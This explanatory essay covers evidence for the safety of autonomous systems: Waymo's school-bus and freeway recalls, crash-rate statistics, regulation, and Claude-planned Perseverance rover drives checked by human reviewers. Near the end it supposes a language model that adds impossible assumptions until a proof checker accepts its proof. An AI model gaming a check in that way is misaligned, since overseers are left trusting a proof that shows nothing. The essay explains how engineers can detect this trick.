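American drivers must stop for a school bus while its red lights flash and its stop arm is out. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars stopped, but some then drove on while children could still be crossing.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed, traces the problem to a software function that kept the car from blocking priority vehicles, such as buses. The function had been in use for some time without causing this problem, but a release dated 20 August changed how the software predicted what other road users would do next. With the new predictions, the software sometimes calculated that the waiting car was in the bus's way and moved it on. On Ariane 5, too, an old function became dangerous because its input had changed.

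The new release reached most of the fleet in mid-September, and Waymo traced the first known case to 22 September. It decided on a correction on 30 October and installed it in stages between 5 and 17 November. According to the report, this followed "successful validation", but the tests are not described, so outsiders could not judge whether they covered more than the cases already known. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions. It recalled the software in 3,067 cars in December, after every car had received the correction. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that, in announcing the recall, Waymo said it believed its recent fixes were sufficient and declined a request from Texas to suspend service in school districts.

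The school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 school bus violations by Waymo cars by the time of the recall. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* quotes the district's lawyer as saying that five of them came after Waymo's letter of 5 November about the new software. Those five are weak evidence that the new software failed, because some cars did not receive it until 17 November.

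NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of a clearer case, from 12 January 2026. An empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for a bus and prompted a remote worker in Michigan to confirm whether it was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Changing the function that had caused the recall could not have prevented this, because the wrong input now came from a person. Five cars with human drivers passed the same bus, which suggests that the human standard Waymo has to beat is imperfect, but does not show that its own car behaved acceptably.

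On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a recall worked, covering 2,895 Waymo cars. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the school-bus incidents happened after Waymo had reported the correction complete. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. A citation requires a camera or a police officer, and schools close for the summer, so a better measure would be the share of school-bus stops at which a car moves too early. By the $3/p$ rule, 3,000 consecutive stops without a violation would support a rate below one in 1,000. A large fleet could collect that evidence fairly quickly, but the count would have to restart with each relevant change. The NTSB is separately investigating the Austin cases and intends to issue recommendations.

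### Construction zones on the freeway

Waymo began its freeway service in 2025 and paused it in May 2026 because of how its cars behaved around construction. According to an NHTSA recall notice, the software might let a car enter a closed construction zone and continue at speed. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) reports that Waymo described more than a dozen such cases and resumed the service later in the year. On 5 November, three of its cars drove into a closed zone near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic.

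California's DMV banned Waymo from the state's freeways starting 11 November, and the company stopped driverless freeway rides in its other markets. By the end of the month, Waymo had recalled all 4,488 of its driverless cars because cars had entered closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped for police hand signals (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

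The ban was a staged release in reverse. The DMV removed the part of the operating domain where the evidence had proved inadequate and allowed service to continue on ordinary streets. It also asked for evidence that the cars can handle construction zones and emergency vehicles in the part it removed.

### What crash rates can show

Waymo's strongest evidence is its crash record. The company claims 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers and 82% fewer crashes with injuries, figures that Potter repeats without a method. Researchers at Waymo set out the method in the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025. They count the crashes of cars without a driver and divide by the miles driven. For human drivers, they take police-reported crashes on comparable roads in the same cities and add an estimate for the injury crashes that nobody reports. The reduction is

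$$1-\frac{\text{Waymo's crashes per mile}}{\text{human drivers' crashes per mile}}.$$

Such figures are imprecise when they are based on small counts. In 2024, Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re compared liability claims for Waymo's cars over 25.3 million miles with a human-driver baseline. Waymo had two injury claims, 92% fewer than the 26 expected from human drivers. But a count of two is compatible with a true average anywhere from 0.24 to 7.2, so the reduction could be as low as 72% or as high as 99%.

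The result also depends on which human drivers Waymo is compared with. The average includes drunk and tired drivers and cars with old brakes. A sober, attentive driver in a new car would crash less often, so Waymo's advantage over that driver must be smaller. The average is the right comparison for estimating what would happen if driverless taxis replaced ordinary traffic, but it is less relevant to a parent deciding whether to let a careful neighbour or a robotaxi drive a child to school.

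Neither comparison was fully independent, since Waymo produced the first and took part in the second. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) independently analyzed federal data and found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles is falling, although the number of accidents in Los Angeles tripled in a year because there were more cars. This result supports the trend but doesn't confirm the 95% figure.

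A more basic problem is that crash rates leave out dangerous behaviour that doesn't lead to a crash. Neither the school-bus violations covered by the recall nor the incident near Burlingame caused a collision, so neither adds to the crash count. A crash may also reveal little about fault. In January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child who ran out from behind a double-parked car near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. NHTSA opened an investigation, noting that other children and a crossing guard were nearby. This counts as one minor-injury crash in the statistics, but a safety engineer would also want to know whether the car should have been driving more slowly in that setting.

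### How many miles without a death

Deaths are the outcome people care about most, and they are rare per mile. At a human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the $3/p$ rule requires

$$\frac{3}{1.09\times10^{-8}}\approx275\ \text{million miles}$$

without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that a car is at least no worse. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research institute RAND published this calculation in 2016. They added that 100 test cars, driving day and night at 25 mph, would need about twelve and a half years.

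Waymo has a much larger fleet. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) reports that the fleet had driven 100 million miles by July 2025 and was adding about 2 million each week. At that pace, it would take until spring 2027 to drive the remaining 175 million miles, but the fleet has grown since.

The record also has to be free of deaths, whoever was to blame, because the human figure includes all of them. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a row of vehicles that included an empty Waymo, and a person in another vehicle died. A single death doesn't make the task impossible, but it raises the number of miles. If $m$ is the number of deaths expected at the human rate, the chance of seeing at most one is $e^{-m}(1+m)$, which falls to 5% at $m=4.74$. The same reasoning gives the next row:

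| Deaths in the record | Expected deaths at the human rate | Miles needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 275 million |
| 1 | 4.74 | 435 million |
| 2 | 6.30 | 578 million |

The human rate of 1.09 is a national average that includes country roads and freeways. If the human rate on the streets where the driverless cars operate is half as high, every figure in the last column doubles.

### When the software changes

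All of this assumes that the same driver covered every mile. The software release that passed school buses was in wide use for about seven weeks before the correction began. At 2 million miles a week, that is 14 million miles. If only those miles count, a record without a death supports a rate below

$$\frac{3}{14\times10^{6}}\approx 21\ \text{deaths per 100 million miles},$$

about 20 times the human rate. A company that updates its software every few months can never collect 275 million miles on one release unless its fleet is enormous.

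Some earlier miles should still count after an update, because most updates leave most behaviour alone, and the sensors, brakes and maps may not change at all. But counting every earlier mile assumes that the update made nothing worse, which is what the developer has to show. Waymo's August release illustrates the risk. It changed how the software predicted the movements of other road users, but the harm appeared in a function for letting buses pass. An engineer listing the affected scenes from the description of the change might well have left out school buses.

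Developers can test a new release by rerunning recorded scenes with the new software. A company with 100 million logged miles has recorded many encounters with school buses, and it can compare what the old and new releases do in each. If the new release moves the car before the bus's stop arm is in, the test fails, even if nobody expected the update to affect this behavior. In a plain replay, however, the bus and the other cars repeat their recorded movements even if the new software does something different, so the scene is no longer realistic after the first difference. From that point on, the developer needs a closed-loop simulation in which the others react, which requires a model of how people behave.

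Miles driven with an earlier release can support a new one in scenes where both behave the same way, but the other scenes need new evidence. No formula determines how many of the old miles still count, so the engineering argument for counting them belongs in the safety case.

### Who checks from outside

In late 2025, Waymo announced that TÜV SÜD, a German testing company, had audited its safety case and remote assistance programmes. An outside review is useful, but a company that hires its auditor also decides what the auditor examines, so the audit lacks the financial independence that IEEE 1012 describes. Programme audits also mainly cover procedures. Two months after the announcement, a remote worker gave the wrong answer about the bus in Austin.

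In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards. Those standards cover features such as brakes and lights but include no test of how well software drives. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) acts after vehicles are on the road, through mandatory crash reports, investigations and recalls. Some states also require permits. California requires one from the DMV for driverless operation and another from its utilities commission for paid rides.

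Europe relies on approval before sale. A 2022 EU regulation on fully automated vehicles requires an authority to examine the developer's safety management and safety concept and to have the vehicle tested. Germany also requires approval of the area where the cars will drive. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires authorised vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, which is a higher standard than the average driver meets. The government has aimed to have the full scheme working in the second half of 2027.

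UN Regulation 157, in force since 2021, covers cars that keep their lane on motorways while a driver stays ready to take over. The UN's vehicle forum has since prepared a global regulation for automated driving, for adoption in 2026. It combines an audit of the developer's safety management, a safety case, tests on tracks and roads, and monitoring after release. The forum drafted one version for countries that approve vehicles in advance and another for countries that rely on self-certification, so the required evidence can be much the same even if countries check it at different times.

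### Self-certification or prior approval

The best argument for self-certification is that if a third of rare events are still new after 100 million miles, no examiner can find them in a few weeks on a test track. A regulator with crash reports and the power to order a recall can act on these events when they happen on the road. Waymo corrected every affected car within 18 days of deciding to, faster than any recall of brakes or airbags could. If the cars really have 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, each month spent waiting for approval also means more people are hurt.

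There is also a strong case for requiring approval before release. People in front of the car bear part of the risk and have no say, so the developer should first have to convince someone else that the car is safe. A recall comes only after the public has been exposed, and the school-bus fault was on the road for weeks before Waymo began to correct it. An approval process can also require the safety case while the design can still change. An examiner would not have needed to foresee the crash involving the Nissan to ask what the car does when a person is underneath it.

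The record doesn't clearly favour either approval before release or recalls afterwards. Cruise had permits from both California agencies, and neither permit prevented the pullover. An approval in July 2025 would have covered a Waymo release that handled school buses correctly, but would have meant little by October, after the software had changed. Prior approval is therefore worth much less if it covers only one version of the software. Recalls have not been reliable either, since NHTSA had to ask in November 2026 whether a correction made a year earlier had worked.

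A permit limited to an operating domain, like the one Waymo now has in California, seems better than a single yes-or-no approval. The permit could also require the developer to list, for each update, the safety case claims that the change might affect, and to show the results of the tests it reran to check them. For the August 2025 release, the list would have included the claim that a car stopped for a school bus stays stopped until the bus has retracted its stop arm.

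## Mars rover drives planned by a language model

In December 2025, NASA's Perseverance rover made two drives on Mars along routes planned mostly by Claude, Anthropic's language model. Engineers cannot verify a language model as they verify flight software, so JPL, which operates the rover, checked Claude's plans before sending them to Mars. People can check a rover's route before it sets off because the rover moves slowly. A driverless car has a fraction of a second to respond to a new scene, so its developer has to collect evidence about the software beforehand.

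### Why rover drivers plan ahead

Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* gives the distance to Mars as 362 million kilometres, which a radio signal covers in about 20 minutes. On 10 December, Perseverance drove 246 metres in two and a half hours, an average of 2.7 centimetres per second. If it had sent back a picture of a hazard, a command to stop would have taken at least 40 minutes to arrive, and at its average speed the rover would have driven another 66 metres by then.

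The mission's human drivers plan each route as a series of waypoints, points where the rover starts following new instructions. According to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026), they usually put waypoints no more than 100 metres apart. Between waypoints, the rover's AutoNav program finds a way around rocks.

### What Claude received and wrote

JPL's engineers gave Claude orbital images from the HiRISE camera on the Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter, slope data from elevation models, and information from years of driving the rover. Claude identified features such as bedrock, boulder fields and sand ripples, and joined ten-metre segments into a continuous path. It then criticised and revised its own waypoints.

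Claude wrote the commands in Rover Markup Language, which engineers originally developed for the earlier Mars Exploration Rover mission. The language is based on XML, a text format that labels every piece of data. An invented plan in such a format (not real Rover Markup Language) could look like this:

```
<drive>
    <waypoint x="10.0" y="0.0" />
    <waypoint x="19.2" y="3.9" />
</drive>
```

A simple program can reject this plan if it contains an unknown command, lacks a coordinate or has a segment much longer than ten metres. The program cannot detect whether Claude swapped east and north, because the swapped coordinates would still be valid numbers.

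### What the drivers changed

According to the opening summary of JPL's announcement, the AI planned a safe route "without the input of human route planners". Other accounts describe more human involvement. NASA's *Mapping Perseverance’s Route With AI* shows that the rover drivers planned the first stretch of the 10 December drive themselves, using images the rover had taken of the ground ahead.

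The drivers also corrected Claude's part of the route, though Anthropic reports that only minor changes were needed. In the one example it gives, the drivers divided the route more finely at a narrow corridor between sand ripples, because ground-level images that Claude did not have showed the ripples more clearly than the orbital images did. JPL's statement that Claude used the same imagery and data as human planners is therefore not quite right.

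The change may have been small, but sand is a serious hazard. An earlier rover, Spirit, drove into a sand trap in 2009 and never got out. Perseverance's navigation software, ENav, would not necessarily have kept it from getting stuck too. *Learning to Drive on Mars* (2026) explains that ENav maps the ground's shape and picks geometrically safe paths, but shape alone does not show where the wheels will slip. The drivers who checked the corridor were therefore looking for a danger that both Claude and the rover could have missed.

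### Half a million variables

JPL ran the drive commands through a "digital twin", a software copy of the rover, and checked more than 500,000 telemetry variables. Telemetry is the data a spacecraft reports about itself, such as its position or the temperature of a motor. JPL says it did this to make sure the commands were fully compatible with the flight software. Anthropic adds that the simulation checked the rover's projected positions and predicted hazards along the route.

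Many of the half a million variables change together, so they amount to fewer than half a million separate safety checks, and neither account gives the limits at which a plan would have failed. If a rock is missing from the simulated terrain, all the variables can look normal on a route that leads straight into it. The mission's daily use of this simulation is a better reason for confidence, because it has given engineers many chances to compare the predictions with real drives.

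### What the rover decided for itself

Claude's work ended before the drives began. On Mars, the rover's conventional software carried out the plan and made the remaining decisions.

| Decision | Made by |
|---|---|
| Where to go and what science to do | people on Earth |
| First stretch on 10 December | rover drivers |
| Waypoints for the rest of that route | Claude, with changes by the drivers |
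| Path around obstacles between waypoints | AutoNav, on the rover |

AutoNav builds a three-dimensional view of the ground from pairs of camera images and picks safe arcs around hazards while the rover keeps moving (Brown, 2026, *Perseverance has driven a marathon across Mars*). JPL's animation of the second drive, *Visualizing Perseverance’s AI-Planned Drive on Mars*, shows the paths AutoNav compared from moment to moment, so the drivers can see afterwards why it chose a particular path.

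AutoNav may pick routes only inside "keep-in zones", which NASA's map marks in green. These zones limit the harm a misplaced waypoint can do, because the rover will not leave the zones to reach it. That protection is weaker if the same model draws both the waypoints and the zones, and NASA does not say in the caption who drew the zones.

Perseverance drove 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres on 10 December. It had covered 411.7 metres in a single Martian day that June, according to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Breaks Own Rover-Driving Record* (2025), so the point of the demonstration was to save the planners' time, not to drive further. The engineers estimate that using Claude will halve route-planning time, but this is a forecast and comes from Anthropic, which has an interest in it.

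Two successful drives are also very weak evidence of safety. The $3/p$ rule is too rough for so few trials, but the exact formula behind it, $(1-p)^2=0.05$, gives $p\approx0.78$, so we can conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than 78% of such drives would fail. The drives tested Claude, the drivers, the simulation and AutoNav together, so they provide little evidence about the quality of Claude's plans.

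### Checking the plan instead of the planner

The case for these drives depends on the checks. Suppose a fraction $p$ of Claude's plans are dangerous, and the checks miss a fraction $q$ of those. The rover then receives a dangerous plan in a fraction $pq$ of cases. If $p$ is 5% and $q$ is 2%, that is one plan in 1,000. JPL can reduce $q$ without knowing how Claude works. It can also replace Claude with a newer model without making a new case, provided the new model's errors are no harder to spot.

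Aviation's software standard, DO-178C, treats tools similarly. If a developer uses a tool to do part of the required work and nobody verifies its output, the developer has to qualify the tool, which means showing that it is reliable enough.

This works only if the rover waits for the checks to finish before it acts. That is easy to arrange on Mars, where a parked rover can usually wait another day. Parking is the kind of safe backup a run-time monitor needs, and its only drawback is delay.

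The model's output must also be limited to commands whose effects engineers already understand. A list of waypoints is a narrow form of output that a reviewer can draw on a map. *OrbitTAMP* (2026) uses a similar restriction for spacecraft that approach one another in orbit. A language model turns an operator's command in ordinary language into a partial mission plan, and other planning programs fill in the waypoints and durations. In one test, the waypoint programs handled 1,000 cases, but the test did not include a language model, so it could not measure how often a model misunderstands the operator.

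Some checks on waypoints are easy to automate. *MMP-A* (2026) describes a path planner in which a language model proposes waypoints from a text description of a map. The program deletes any waypoint that lies inside an obstacle, and adds the start and the goal if the model has left them out. According to the paper, the remaining waypoints can still be geometrically inaccurate. A check also has to cover the whole path between waypoints and the width of the rover. For example, two waypoints might be ten metres apart, with a boulder of one metre radius centred half a metre to the side of the midpoint between them. Both waypoints are clear of the boulder, but the straight line between them runs through it.

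A simulator can check a planned drive only on the terrain it contains. If it uses the orbital map that Claude planned from, an error in the map affects both the plan and the check. Schiaparelli's simulations had the same weakness, because they contained the engineers' wrong assumption about the rotation sensor.

The last safeguard is a reviewer who knows something the model doesn't and has the authority to change the plan. Perseverance's drivers met both conditions, and they used ground-level images to correct the route. Catching errors may become harder if the plans are nearly always good, because a driver who has approved 200 routes without finding a serious error will probably check the next one less closely, especially if the system is meant to save time. JPL could mix plans with known errors into the normal work to measure how many get through. If the drivers and the simulation together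 catch 49 out of 50, $q$ is about 2% for errors of that kind.

### Explanations for the reviewer

A language model can also help people review a plan that other software wrote. *Large Language Model Explainability for Planning Lunar Rover Trajectories under Uncertainty* (Ho, Adang and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant for a simulated rover modelled on NASA's VIPER lunar mission. A conventional search program plans the route, which has to include three drill sites and end within 24 hours. The assistant cannot override the planner, but scientists can ask it to explain the route or to rerun the planner with a different start time or an extra stop.

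With OpenAI's GPT-5.4 as the language model, 90.9% of the answers were faithful to the planner's output, compared with 26.7% without the planning tools and mission documents. The score more than tripled (the paper's figure of nearly 65% for the improvement is in percentage points), but about one answer in eleven was still unfaithful. A scientist who approves a route because of a wrong explanation has not really checked it, so the planner's own numbers should be visible next to the assistant's answer.

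### Too slow for fast control

Ho and colleagues also found that the assistant took an average of about 11 seconds to answer a question with GPT-5.4 and 30 seconds with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. These times are fine for planning a day's drive. But a car at 20 m/s travels more than 200 metres in 11 seconds, and Mars Polar Lander had to stop its engines within 50 milliseconds of touchdown.

A faster model would not be enough to make this method work in a fast control loop, because checking also takes time. A person needs at least several seconds to understand a route on a map, and a simulation that predicts the next minute must finish well before that minute ends. Each command in a fast control loop also depends on a sensor reading taken only a moment earlier, so engineers cannot prepare and review the commands the day before. They have to verify the controller itself or add a monitor that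 checks it as it runs.

### When a model writes the control program

Having the language model write the control program in advance is one way to avoid the time limit. The model is then not involved when the vehicle moves, so engineers can spend weeks checking the program. But they have far more to check, because a control program must respond correctly to every input it receives in service, while a drive plan runs once, over ground that the drivers can look at beforehand. A single successful simulation is therefore not enough, and the program needs the same requirements, tests and proofs as one written by a person.

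A language model can write those too, and then one misunderstanding can end up in all of them. Suppose an engineer asks for software that keeps a drone below 120 metres, meaning its height above the ground. The model interprets this as the height above the take-off point and writes everything accordingly:

| Part | What the model writes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | The drone descends if it is more than 120 m above its take-off point. | agrees with the code |
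| Code | `if height > 120 then descend` | compiles |
| Tests | At 130 m the drone descends, and at 110 m it does not. | pass, with full code coverage |
| Proof | For every height above 120 m, the program commands a descent. | the proof checker accepts it |

The drone then takes off from a hill and flies over a valley 80 metres lower. At 110 metres above its take-off point, it is 190 metres above the ground, which is 70 metres too high, and the program does nothing. This happens even though every part of the evidence is correct and agrees with the rest.

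Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose the model misunderstands 2% of requests, and tests by a separate author catch 90% of the resulting errors. Then 0.2% of the programs contain an undetected misunderstanding. Now suppose the model writes the tests as well and repeats its misunderstanding in 80% of the cases. If the tests catch 90% of the rest, the share of faulty programs that pass is

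$$0.02\times(0.8+0.2\times0.1)=0.0164,$$

or 1.6%, about eight times as many. Asking a second model to write the tests should help, but two models that learned from much of the same text may misread a sentence in the same way, just as the separate student programmers in Knight and Leveson's experiment made some of the same mistakes.

Claude's review of its own waypoints had this weakness on a small scale. Claude could improve the route based on the orbital images, but it could not find ripples that those images showed poorly. Similarly, the models in *Can LLMs Do Rocket Science?* mixed kilometres with metres in their trajectory programs. If such a model also calculates the expected answer for a test, it may make the same mistake there, and the test will then pass despite the error.

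Proof tools reduce how much people have to trust. A proof checker is a fairly small program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the one before. It rejects a wrong proof whether a person or a language model wrote it. An engineer can therefore skip the proof, which may be thousands of lines long, and read only the statement it proves.

That statement needs careful reading, because a model that cannot prove the original property may add assumptions until the proof succeeds. If an assumption can never be true, for example that the height is both above 120 metres and below 100, the statement holds for any program. Engineers can catch this by asking the tool for at least one input that satisfies all the assumptions. This check would not find the misunderstanding about the drone's height, because the assumptions in that case can all be true at once.

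Someone other than the model therefore has to define what the requirement means and supply some of the expected results. For the drone, an engineer could simulate a flight from a hilltop and calculate the height above ground from a terrain map, without using any numbers from the model's program. Over the valley, the calculated height would be 190 metres, and the test would fail.
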